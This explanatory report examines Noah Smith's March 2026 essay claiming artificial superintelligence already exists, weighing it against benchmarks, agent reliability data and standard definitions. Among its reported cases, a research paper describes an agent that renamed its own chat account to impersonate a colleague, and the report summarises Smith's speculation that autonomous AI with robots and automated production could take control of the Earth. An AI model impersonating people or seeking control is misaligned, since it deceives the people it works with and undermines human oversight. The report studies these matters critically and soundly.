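# Noah Smith's argument that artificial superintelligence is already here

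## What did Noah Smith claim, and when?

Noah Smith, an economist who writes for a general audience, published the essay *Superintelligence is already here, today* in his newsletter, Noahpinion, in early March 2026. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) usually means AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all kinds of mental work, and the debate about it is mostly over when it will arrive. Smith argued that it already had. He wrote that the AI of that month could reason in language roughly as well as a person and also had a computer's speed and memory, which he thought was enough to call it superintelligence. He thought AI might never get far beyond people at some things, and he expected its greatest benefit to be faster science.

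Smith does not work in AI, as he told his readers in *My thoughts on AI safety* in December 2025. The hosts of Justified Posteriors, a podcast on which he discussed the economics of AI, introduced him as a "prominent blogger and economist" in a blurb he reprinted in *Roundup #78*. He is not a mathematician either, though much of his evidence comes from mathematics. Most of his evidence is therefore second-hand: interviews with the mathematician Terence Tao, scientists' accounts of how they use AI, and company announcements. Smith adds an interpretation of this evidence, which readers can assess without deferring to him on the technology.

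Smith published *Superintelligence is already here, today* on Noahpinion in early March 2026. The exact day is unclear, but it was no later than the 5th, because an online library of articles had stored the post's opening by then. Comments under the post fit that date. One reader describes working with GPT-5.2, then a current OpenAI model. Another complains that Smith left out a political dispute over AI from "the last few days" and links to an essay on it by Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser.

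The news site Asia Times republished the full text with Smith's permission. Its version includes updates that Smith added after the piece first appeared, where he quotes and answers readers.

### The terms

The systems Smith had in mind are built around a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a neural network, a program with a very large number of internal settings, which developers adjust by training it on enormous amounts of text. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. An LLM produces text by predicting a small piece, adding it to the text so far, and predicting the next piece from the whole. By early 2026 the leading models also used this process to work through a problem at length before answering, which developers call reasoning.

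An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, so it can carry out a task with many steps by itself, whereas a chatbot waits for the user after each reply. Smith (2026), in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, describes an agent as a program that "keeps applying AI over and over until a task is complete". Agents made "vibe coding" possible, in which a person describes software in ordinary words and the agent writes it.

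Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Smith mentions ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles on coloured grids, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic subjects. Developers can tune a model to do well on a benchmark without making it better at anything else, so a high score is weaker evidence of general ability than it looks.

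Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on how broad that range must be. When Smith wrote, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, still expected it to arrive in the future. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* gives the ordinary meaning of superintelligence, a system that exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains. Smith uses the word more loosely, for AI that can do mental work no person can do, even if people still beat it at other things. One of his readers objected in the comments that this usage "muddies the water".

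A month earlier, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) had argued in the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. Smith went further and claimed that artificial superintelligence is already here.

The last term, jagged, means that AI is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others that people find equally easy or hard. Kirgis (2026) relays an example in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, a survey of AI progress from 24 March. A user named Kenton Varda asked Claude Opus 4.6 to play tic-tac-toe on an online whiteboard. The model worked out how to draw on the board by sending commands directly to the whiteboard's software, which takes some programming skill, but then lost the game. Smith accepts that AI is jagged but replies that people are too, since chimpanzees have better working memory than people and his pet rabbit tells sounds apart better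 than he does.

### What AI could do in early March 2026

When Smith wrote the essay, the leading models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 at about the same time. Smith's claim was about the AI that existed then, and all of these models are well behind those of December 2026.

Mathematics was their most striking subject. AI had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a harder test, called First Proof, that followed in February. Mathematicians picked ten research-level questions that were unlikely to have appeared in any model's training data, and entrants had a week to have their models solve them. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help.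 Quanta compared moving from the Olympiad to First Proof with going from the start of an ambitious college mathematics course to the end of graduate school.

Software was the other area of strength. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model can complete. By late February Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 14.5 hours on this measure, though in the discussion of *AI 157 burn the boats* on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that METR's own staff had called the figure noisy. The most widely shared version of METR's chart counts a task as within reach if the model succeeds half the time. Kirgis prefers the version that requires 80 per cent, because real work often involves completing several tasks in a row. A model with a 50 per cent chance of success at each task would complete three in a row one time in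 eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5); at 80 per cent, it would do so about half the time.

Common sense had been a well-known weakness of AI models, but they were improving. SimpleBench tests it with questions such as how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan after three minutes, and good high-school students score about 75 per cent. OpenAI's o1, which could do graduate-level mathematics, scored about half that, but by March 2026, a year and a half later, the best models roughly matched people. Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly completed the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark. Models could also operate a computer through its ordinary screens, but so slowly that a person in a hurry would still do the job themselves.

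There were early signs of AI helping to build AI. In one experiment that Kirgis reports, researchers gave leading models ten hours and a single graphics processor, the kind of chip AI runs on, and told them to improve some small open models by training them further. Opus 4.6 raised the small models' average score on a set of benchmarks from 7.5 per cent to 23.2 per cent. The companies that made the small models had reached 51.1 per cent with their own further training, using far more computing power and time.

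The list of failures was just as long:

- Models still hallucinated, which is to say that they stated false things as fact instead of admitting ignorance, and on one test the more capable models did so more often.
- They had become much more accurate at repeated attempts on the same task, but hardly more consistent.
- GPT-5.4 found 97.3 per cent of the planted items in a short text and 36.6 per cent in the longest ones, by OpenAI's own figures of 5 March.
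- On a set of research engineering problems that had each held up OpenAI's own work by more than a day, the best model solved about 8 per cent.

In February, Smith had named two such limits that were important to his later argument, the lack of long-term memory and the inability to learn on the job. He expected engineers to solve both eventually. A theoretical physicist who agreed with the March essay wrote on Noahpinion that GPT-5.2 did in minutes what took a doctoral student days, but also made "bone-headed assumptions" no human would make. The physicist still had to supervise it closely.

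### The four claims

Smith makes four claims in the essay, and he holds them with quite different degrees of confidence.

Smith flatly states the claim in his title, that artificial superintelligence is already here. He argues that human-level reasoning, combined with the speed, memory and processing power that computers had before 2022, amounts to superintelligence because it lets AI do things no person can, such as read an entire scientific literature in a few minutes. This report calls this the combination argument. His claim is about March 2026, so better models in later years cannot make it true.

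Smith is far more tentative about the limits of AI. He writes that there is "a nonzero chance" that it never gets much better than people at most of the things people did better than computers in 2021. His reason is that humans may already be near the best possible performance at spotting patterns in thin data, turning them into judgement, and putting them into words. He exempts mathematics from this ceiling conjecture, because he would be surprised if AI did not soon reason at a superhuman level in that field.

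Smith also expects AI to speed up research enormously, even if it never reasons better than a fairly smart person. He takes AI's dangers seriously, but gives better science as the main reason for building it. In March he said it was "not clear yet" whether this speedup had begun, but he thought it would become clear within a few months and certainly within a few years.

Smith makes his most alarming claim in a digression. He bets that the AI of March 2026 could defeat humanity and take control of the Earth if it also had three things: permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and a fully automated production chain for AI. He concedes that he might be wrong about the AI of that time, but doubts that he would still be wrong three or four years later. No AI had these three things at the time, and he suggests that a society unwilling to hand over control should think about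 restricting one or more of them.

### The essays before and after

Smith returned to the subject of superintelligence repeatedly in 2026, and his use of the word changed. On 15 December 2025, in the post where he said that he did not work in AI, he still described superintelligence as something that people might one day invent. He called it "godlike" and said that asking what it would do was like ants five million years ago asking what humans would do to their anthills.

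*You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* followed on 13 February 2026, about three weeks before the March essay. In it, Smith wrote that people would stop being the most intelligent beings on the planet within a couple of years, and arguably already had. He used pets as a comparison, writing that people keep rabbits because a rabbit cannot overpower them, but that from now on everyone would be sleeping next to a tiger. In March he dropped "arguably" and declared that superintelligence was here. The superintelligence he described was also much less godlike, since it was software that his readers had on their laptops.

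In July he published *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* on Noahpinion. He wrote that AGI or ASI, "or whatever you want to call it", was now certainly here, but that the world remained much the same. He asked whether intelligence itself brings diminishing returns, and how machines might make people much richer even if it does. He also quoted his own earlier passage on the ceiling conjecture, mistakenly saying that it came from a post "a year earlier", when it came from his March 2026 essay, published about four months before.

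The August essay is Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes*. Smith wrote it in the week that OpenAI announced that its new model, Astra, had solved ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* dates the announcement to 1 August. Smith now said that AI would soon be better at mathematics than any human, though he left open whether it could yet make truly original leaps. Most of the essay is about what is left for mathematicians, who he expects will keep their jobs but lose their standing as heroes.

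On 20 November, Smith published *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026). The title refers to an old hypothesis about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes the next AI better, and that AI then does the research better still. Progress might go faster and faster until AI is far beyond people. Smith sets out the arguments on both sides, some of which he had already published, including a guest post on 27 September by Ramez Naam, who thinks no such explosion is imminent. Nearly every conversation about AI safety that Smith heard in San Francisco was about whether an explosion was near and whether to slow AI down to prevent it. He had grown increasingly sceptical that this was the right thing to discuss.

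## How does the argument work?

Smith never lays the combination argument out in steps, and much of the March essay is illustration. The steps are these:

1. Computers have exceeded people in speed, memory and calculation for decades.
2. People did not want to call those abilities intelligence, because machines had little else. They kept the word for what machines could not do, such as recognising patterns, reasoning and using ordinary language.
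3. LLMs now do most of those things about as well as a person.
4. One system therefore has both sets of abilities, and together they let it do mental work that no person can do.
5. A system that can do a wide range of mental work that no person can do is superintelligent.

Therefore, artificial superintelligence is already here.

The conclusion depends on premise 5, which Smith leaves unstated. Whether that premise fits the usual definitions is a separate question. The conclusion does not depend on premise 2, which Smith includes to explain why people might have missed the arrival of superintelligence. In the text that Asia Times republished, he supposes that a century ago most people would have counted fast calculation and a good memory as part of intelligence. He gives no evidence for this, but little of the argument depends on it.

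On premise 3, Smith judges intelligence by its results. In February he had written that "intelligence is as intelligence does", and that a submarine outpaces any fish without paddling its fins. It therefore does not matter to him that an LLM works by statistical prediction, as long as the output is good.

His examples for premise 4 are about scale. Besides reading a whole literature in minutes, AI can be expert in every complex subject at once, while a person can master one or two. An agent can work on a proof or a program without food, sleep or breaks, and it writes far faster than anyone. The physicist who commented on the essay gave a more concrete example, in which GPT was asked whether a concept existed in other disciplines and listed several fields with the name each used for it. This is a better example than writing speed because a person with more time could write as much, but nobody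 lives long enough to learn every field.

Smith passes over a gap in premise 4. A computer's memory and arithmetic are exact, but running on a computer does not make an LLM exact. It stores what it learned in training as statistical patterns and can get a fact wrong when reconstructing it from them. It can also overlook things in a text it is reading, as GPT-5.4 did with most of the planted items in the longest texts. To get exact results, it has to use a computer much as a person would, by running a program or searching a database. One of Smith's readers similarly warned that mistakes are more likely when a model calculates "through tokens instead of code". Agents routinely run code, so they do combine an LLM with a computer's exactness, but the model still has to choose the right tool and use it correctly.

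Smith also calls AI's memory "essentially infinite", though three weeks earlier he had listed the lack of long-term memory among its weaknesses. Both can be true, because a model can search a vast store of documents and still retain nothing from its earlier work.

### The four-colour theorem

Smith uses the four-colour theorem as his example of a computer doing superhuman mental work before modern AI. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share one. Francis Guthrie conjectured it in 1852, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer. In Smith's account, people worked out that checking a very large number of cases would settle the question, and the computer then checked them, a mental task that people could not do.

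Appel and Haken's proof depends on a list of small arrangements of regions. Every map must contain at least one arrangement from the list. Each arrangement is also "reducible", which means, roughly, that if four colours suffice for every smaller map, they suffice for any map containing that arrangement. If some maps needed five colours, the smallest of them would contain an arrangement from the list. Four colours would suffice for every smaller map, so they would suffice for this one too, which is a contradiction.

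Smith's term "brute force" understates Appel and Haken's share of the work on the four-color problem. According to Robin Wilson's *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (2016), the computer tested about 2,000 arrangements for reducibility, and the project took some 1,200 hours of computer time. Appel and Haken estimated that checking the output for one of the harder arrangements by hand would have taken someone about five years of 40-hour weeks. But after years of experiments with the computer, the two men built the final list of arrangements by hand, using 487 rules and examining about 10,000 local cases.

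The example shows that half a century ago, a computer could already do mental work beyond any person. It also shows why premise 5 has to specify a wide range of work. If one such task were enough, the University of Illinois's computer would have counted as a superintelligence in 1976. Smith does not think it did, because he says the older machines were powerful but narrow. The breadth has to come from premise 3, so the argument depends on how good an LLM's general reasoning is.

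Many mathematicians distrusted the proof because nobody could check the computer's part by hand. But Appel's daughter Laurel found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors, in 700 pages of the part done by hand. She corrected all but 50 herself, and the rest took five days. The mistakes did not invalidate the proof, because Appel and Haken could replace a faulty arrangement with others. When four other mathematicians returned to the problem in the 1990s, they were more worried about the part done by hand than the computer's, and they used a computer for both parts in their own version.

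In 2004 the computer scientist Georges Gonthier used the proof-checking program Coq to verify a proof of the four colour theorem. According to Gonthier's *The Four Colour Theorem*, people need to review only the statement of the theorem, because Coq checks the other 99.8 per cent against the rules of logic.

None of this explained why the theorem is true. The mathematician Ian Stewart complained that the answer looked like "a kind of monstrous coincidence", and Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) presents the theorem as a famous example of a solved problem that still leaves mathematicians dissatisfied. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026) gives a fast method for colouring maps, but it too relies on computer code, which sceptics can download and run. Smith's argument requires only that a result be correct, even if no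 one finds it illuminating.

### Benchmarks and the "last mile"

Smith thinks the usual tests of AGI obscure the superintelligence he is describing. He writes that most of them, including ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam, focus on what computers could not do in 2021. They measure progress on premise 3 but not the abilities in premise 1. An AI could score at human level on every such test and still do things no person can, because it works so much faster.

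Smith has a point about puzzles, where a correct answer normally earns the same mark whether it took a second or an hour. His description fits Humanity's Last Exam less well, because its questions cover so many subjects that no one person could expect to answer most of them. A model's breadth of knowledge, which Smith counts among its superhuman abilities, therefore raises its score.

Smith also suggests that LLMs, reasoning and agents may be a "last mile" event, a term usually used for the final stretch of a network, from the main line to the customer. On this view, computers already had most of what superhuman intelligence requires, and people supplied the rest until LLMs could. In his evolutionary explanation, brains have little room, so people evolved to specialise in finding patterns in limited data and communicating them. When people began to automate mental work, they started with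 calculation and memory, where they were weakest and help was most useful.

A simpler explanation for why computers did arithmetic before language is that engineers could write down the rules of arithmetic, but nobody could write down the rules for understanding a sentence. One reader cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers often struggle with what people find easy, and said LLMs broke it by turning language into a great deal of matrix multiplication. If computers did arithmetic first because it was easy to program, we can't tell from the order whether language and judgement were a small remaining gap or the larger part of intelligence.

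### Chimpanzees and rabbits

Smith compares people with animals to argue that a jagged intelligence, one that is strong at some tasks and weak at others, is still an intelligence. He writes that chimpanzees are better than people at game theory and working memory, yet nobody concludes that people are not truly intelligent. Both claims about chimpanzees come from real experiments, but the one about memory has not held up well.

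Working memory is the small amount of information that someone can keep in mind while using it. For *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007) trained three chimpanzee mothers and their young to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In their best-known test, five numerals appeared for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them, and the squares had to be touched in the order of the numerals they hid. The shortest time is too brief for the eyes to explore the screen. The researchers compared Ai, the best mother, and her son Ayumu, the best young chimpanzee, with nine university students. Ayumu scored about the same at every duration, while the students did worse as the time got shorter. Ai scored below the students' average.

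Ayumu had also had far more practice than the students, who each took a single test session. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) let two people practise the same task, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy of about 79 per cent. But *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (Martin, Bhui and colleagues, 2014) reports that, as of 2014, nobody had matched his speed and accuracy on a harder version with nine numerals, in which touching the first makes the rest disappear.

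Broader comparisons favour people. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that chimpanzees can hold about two items (plus or minus one) in working memory, while people can hold about seven (plus or minus two). They put chimpanzees level with children of four or five. Seed Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory* reports a 2019 experiment in which chimpanzees, without long training, performed at the level of seven-year-old children. Smith's general statement is therefore wrong, although one young chimpanzee was remarkably good at one kind of task.

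The game-theory claim comes from experiments by Martin and colleagues in which two players each pressed left or right. The Matcher won if their choices agreed, and the Mismatcher won if they differed. Game theory predicts how often each player should choose each side at a Nash equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing strategy alone. Suppose that a match on the left pays the Matcher three times as much as a match on the right. The Mismatcher should then press right 75 per cent of the time, because the Matcher then earns the same on average from either side (0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1). The Matcher should choose each side half the time, despite the bigger prize on the left.

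In three games with different rewards, the theory predicted that Mismatchers would press right 50, 75 and 80 per cent of the time. The chimpanzees did so 50, 73 and 79 per cent of the time. In the one game that people also played, the chimpanzees' choices differed from the equilibrium by about 2 percentage points on average, and the people's choices differed by about 13. The gap remained when the researchers compared only the first 400 trials.

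This is better evidence than the memory test, but it covers only one kind of two-button contest. The chimpanzees were mothers and their offspring playing for food, while the people were strangers who could not talk to each other. Martin and colleagues say more closely matched experiments would be important for establishing the difference. They also expect people to do better than other species in games that reward cooperation, where language is useful.

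Smith's analogy survives these corrections. The rabbit in his example hears better than people, who still count as intelligent, so being worse at a few tasks cannot by itself disqualify AI. But the analogy supports little more than that. People can run a laboratory without a rabbit's hearing, whereas the models of March 2026 had trouble remembering earlier work and sticking to facts, which both matter in almost any long piece of mental work. The two people who caught up with Ayumu did so by practising, but the models, each of which the physicist in the comments described as "trapped like a fly in cognitive amber", could not learn lastingly from practice while in use.

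*The Shape of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from December 2025, makes the same comparison. Like Smith, it describes human ability as uneven, and it borrows the data scientist Colin Fraser's drawings of people and AI as two spiky stars. According to the essay, the AI star's spikes get longer as models improve, but the gaps between them remain. The claim that the gaps remain is doubtful, given how quickly models caught up with people on the common-sense questions in SimpleBench. It is harder to answer the essay's other point, that most real tasks require several abilities at once. One task therefore often includes something AI does very well and something it does badly, which a person then has to do.

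### Does speed multiply reasoning or mistakes?

Smith argues that AI handles language, concepts and patterns "well enough" that a computer's speed and memory make it superhuman. His argument depends on what counts as "well enough", which varies by task.

A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will usually fail a task that requires 100 correct steps, if its errors are independent. Its chance of completing the task is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, and working faster does not improve that chance.

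Smith's example of reading a literature supports his argument better than his example of proving theorems, because errors in reading do less damage. A model that misreads one paper in a hundred will get about 10 wrong out of 1,000, but the other 990 summaries will still be good. In a proof, one false step can invalidate everything after it.

Checking changes the figures for the 100-step task. Suppose that a checker looks at every step, never rejects correct work, and makes the model redo any step where it catches a mistake:

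| Checking | Errors left per step | Chance of 100 correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% |
| Catches half of the mistakes | about 0.5% | about 60% |
| Catches nine in ten | about 0.1% | about 90% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that small improvements in accuracy at each step can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it can complete ln(s) / ln(p) steps with an overall success rate of s. For a success rate of one half, that is about 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and about 693 at 99.9 per cent.

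Real agents follow the simple formula only loosely. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human roughly fits METR's results, but he called the evidence only suggestive. Other data look worse for long tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 attempts by ten models. One model, Qwen3 30B, completed 22 per cent of long tasks when the formula predicted 33 per cent, which suggests that one mistake makes others more likely. The three strongest models still completed at least 79 per cent of the longest tasks. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from an error.

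*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The researchers had Claude annotate 95 failed runs, and 72 per cent of them contained evidence contradicting the agent's error before the run failed. In 88 per cent of those cases, no agent acted on it. The sample includes only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents fail, but it suggests that a separate checker could often have found evidence of the error.

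Developers can build such checks into the work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a method that splits a task into the smallest possible steps, corrects errors at each one, and discards any output whose structure suggests a mistake. This works when someone can divide the task that finely, but it is hard to see how to do that for choosing a research question.

Speed is most valuable when the final answer is easy to check. If the model with a 37 per cent chance of success attempts the whole task ten times independently, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 99 per cent. The computer's speed makes ten attempts practical, and if a program can pick out a correct one, the whole system becomes very reliable. Without such a program, the user has to work out which of the ten answers are wrong, and about six will be.

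In March, one of Smith's readers wrote that running dozens or hundreds of agents on obscure problems makes mistakes much more likely. Automatic checking would help a lot, the reader added, but it was unclear how to check some kinds of proof. Another reader had never heard of an AI translating a published paper in one go into a form suitable for Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs line by line. Smith agreed that AI could not do this yet, but thought it could speed up the process a lot.

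A later example of speed and reasoning working together, which supports Smith's argument, comes from mathematics. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching much further ahead than any person could. In fields where answers can only be checked by slow experiments or expert opinion, a model can produce them much faster than anyone can tell which are right.

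## Does today's AI meet the usual definitions of superintelligence?

Today's AI does not meet the usual definitions of superintelligence. The models Smith wrote about in March 2026 fell short, and so do the much stronger models companies have released since. Most definitions compare AI with people across nearly all mental work, while Smith points to things AI can do that people can't. The weaker claim that AI has reached AGI is easier to defend, partly because people define AGI in so many ways.

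### Good and Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good gave the earliest well-known definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good wrote "all" because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could begin recursive self-improvement. Scientific American traces today's expectation of superintelligence to this argument. Smith concedes that people are still better at some things, so the AI of March 2026 does not meet Good's definition.

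The philosopher Nick Bostrom relaxed the standard slightly in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He uses the word for any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest", which allows a few exceptions. But Smith describes the AI of March 2026 as reasoning about as well as a person, so by his account it does not greatly exceed people at reasoning, however good its memory is.

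Bostrom also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, and Smith's description has something in common with two of them.

Today's AI comes closest to meeting Bostrom's definition of speed superintelligence, a system that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". His example is a human brain simulated at ten thousand times its normal speed, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The AI Smith describes has the speed, but the definition also requires it to do everything a person can.

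That requirement makes a large practical difference. Suppose a project takes a person 100 hours, and AI can do 90 hours of the work a thousand times faster but can't do the other ten. The AI's part takes about five minutes, but the person still needs ten hours for the rest, so the whole project is only about ten times faster.

Collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds organised so that they vastly outperform any existing system, including companies and scientific communities, across many very general domains. This resembles Smith's picture of tireless agents working through long lists of problems. Such a group does best on work that its members can split up and do separately. Large teams of agents already do some work of this kind faster than any human organisation could, but they don't yet outperform the best organisations at most kinds of work.

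The last form, quality superintelligence, is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom compares the gap to the one between people and other animals. Smith doesn't claim that the AI of March 2026 has reached this level, and his combination argument is meant to show that AI can be superintelligent without reaching it.

Bostrom would accept much of that argument. He lists speed, storage and easy copying among the advantages a digital mind would have over a biological one, so a machine that matched people at everything would quickly pass them. But Smith starts from a machine that matches people at most things.

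### Measures of intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It makes no comparison with people:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its intelligence.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is never more than 1.
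- μ is one of those environments, such as a maze or a game.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.

An agent is intelligent if it earns high rewards in many environments, and simpler environments count for more. Each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight.

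This measure penalizes a jagged system less than Good's or Bostrom's definition does. Suppose there were only two environments, with descriptions of 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earned the full reward in the simpler one and none in the other would score 0.125, while an agent that earned half the reward in both would score 0.078.

But the formula doesn't support Smith's claim either. It has no threshold score for superintelligence, and nobody can calculate it exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. It also doesn't account for speed, the advantage that Smith emphasises most. In Legg and Hutter's model, the agent and the environment take turns, so an agent that thinks for a year before each move earns the same reward as one that makes the same moves immediately.

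Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggested a more practical approach in *Levels of AGI* (2023), rating performance and generality separately. A narrow system does one task or a small set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of mental work, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow system at this level in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
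| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri, Apple's voice assistant |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, a writing checker |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |

Morris and colleagues use the term "artificial superintelligence" only for a general system at the superhuman level. In 2023 they rated ChatGPT "emerging", the lowest level for general systems. To be rated at a level, a general system must reach it on most tasks, so it can be superhuman at some tasks but only competent overall.

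The AI Smith describes fits that last case well. It has the breadth of a general system and is superhuman at some tasks, so it ranks as competent AGI at best on this scale. Later models rank higher, but they are still not better than everyone at most tasks.

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and colleagues published another measure, *A Definition of AGI*. It sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Following a theory that psychologists developed from human test results, it divides intelligence into ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth up to 10 per cent of the total. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored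 57 per cent. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

This score gives little support to the combination argument, because each ability is worth at most 10 per cent. A model that knows every subject gets the same marks for knowledge as one that knows as much as an educated adult, and its extra knowledge can't make up for a lack of memory. This limit is reasonable in a test of whether AI has every ability a person has, and it means that a score of 100 per cent would show only that AI had reached AGI.

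### The objection to Smith's use of the word

In the comments on Noahpinion, the reader who complained that Smith "muddies the water" defined intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals, general intelligence as the flexibility to use any information for any goal, and superintelligence as a more powerful general intelligence. On this view, a system well below human level at many common-sense tasks lacks the generality required for either general intelligence or superintelligence.

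Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, made a similar objection in May 2026. He argued that being able to do things people can't is different from being able to do the things they can. For decades, for example, search engines have looked through billions of web pages in less than a second, which nobody could do, but they couldn't write the report someone wanted the pages for.

Smith could reply that an LLM can write the report. This is a partly fair answer, and it is why his argument depends on general reasoning as well as speed. But it also means he can't dismiss the things AI does badly as irrelevant, because an AI without broad human-level ability would just be a very fast search engine.

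In the text that Asia Times republished, Smith explains why he uses a different standard. He grants that whether AI will surpass people at everything may be the most important question for the economy, because it affects whether AI replaces workers or assists them. He thinks it matters less for who controls the planet, since people came to dominate animals that were better than them at particular tasks. The right threshold therefore depends on what someone is worried about, but this doesn't show that AI had already crossed one in March. Smith's own bet about AI taking control was about a system with permanent autonomy, capable robots and an automated supply chain, which no AI had.

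The reader who objected also doubted the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence". It seems to depend on intelligence being like a group of problems in computer science where a fast method for solving any one would provide a fast method for solving all the others. If so, a machine that could do one sufficiently hard mental task could do them all, and superintelligence would arrive at a definite moment. The reader thinks this assumption is false, and suspects that Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic agree, because they usually write about powerful AI or particular abilities instead.

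The evidence supports the reader. A model that can program a whiteboard but still loses at tic-tac-toe has clearly acquired its abilities separately. This casts doubt on Smith's claim that superintelligence has arrived, and equally on the expectation that it will arrive on a particular day.

### Has AGI arrived?

In a *Nature* article published a month before Smith's essay, Chen, Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that AI has general intelligence by the standards people apply to each other. Everyone agrees that people are generally intelligent, even though they make mistakes and nobody is good at everything. They conclude that a machine doesn't have to be perfect, universal or humanlike to be generally intelligent. As part of their evidence, they cite a version of the Turing test in which judges talk to a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The judges took GPT-4.5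 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the real people.

Smith endorsed the article in the comments under his essay. It supports his premise that LLMs do most mental work about as well as a person, but not the essay's title, because Chen and colleagues treat superintelligence as a higher standard than general intelligence.

The novelist and programmer Robin Sloan had declared even earlier that AGI had arrived. Sloan (2026), in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, argues that "general" is the important word. Earlier landmark systems each did the one thing their makers trained them for. Sloan dates AGI from GPT-3, a model OpenAI described in 2020, because it did better on a wide range of language tasks than models trained specifically for those tasks. He also admits a political motive. Companies can keep asking for more money and electricity as long as AGI is always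 about to arrive, and he wants people to agree that it is here so that they can ask what it is good for.

Sloan's definition is clear but very easy to meet. Even GPT-3, which often couldn't do simple arithmetic, meets it. Sloan accepts that large models have severe limitations, and he distinguishes their immediate generality from the "eventual generality" of a diligent person, who can get better at almost anything by working at it. Most people waiting for AGI mean something closer to eventual generality.

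Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, also says that AGI is here. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the same when the company launched GPT-6 Astra. Both men run companies that benefit from such claims. Like Smith, the investor Clifford Sosin made the stronger claim that superintelligence had arrived. In a passage that Smith quoted on Noahpinion in July, Sosin wrote that people probably hadn't noticed because it was "kind of incremental".

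Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI much more strictly, as a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities people have. He thinks it is still to come, and in October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that he expected it within two to three years. He has suggested testing whether a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Almost no human could pass that test, so it compares AI with the best that people have ever done.

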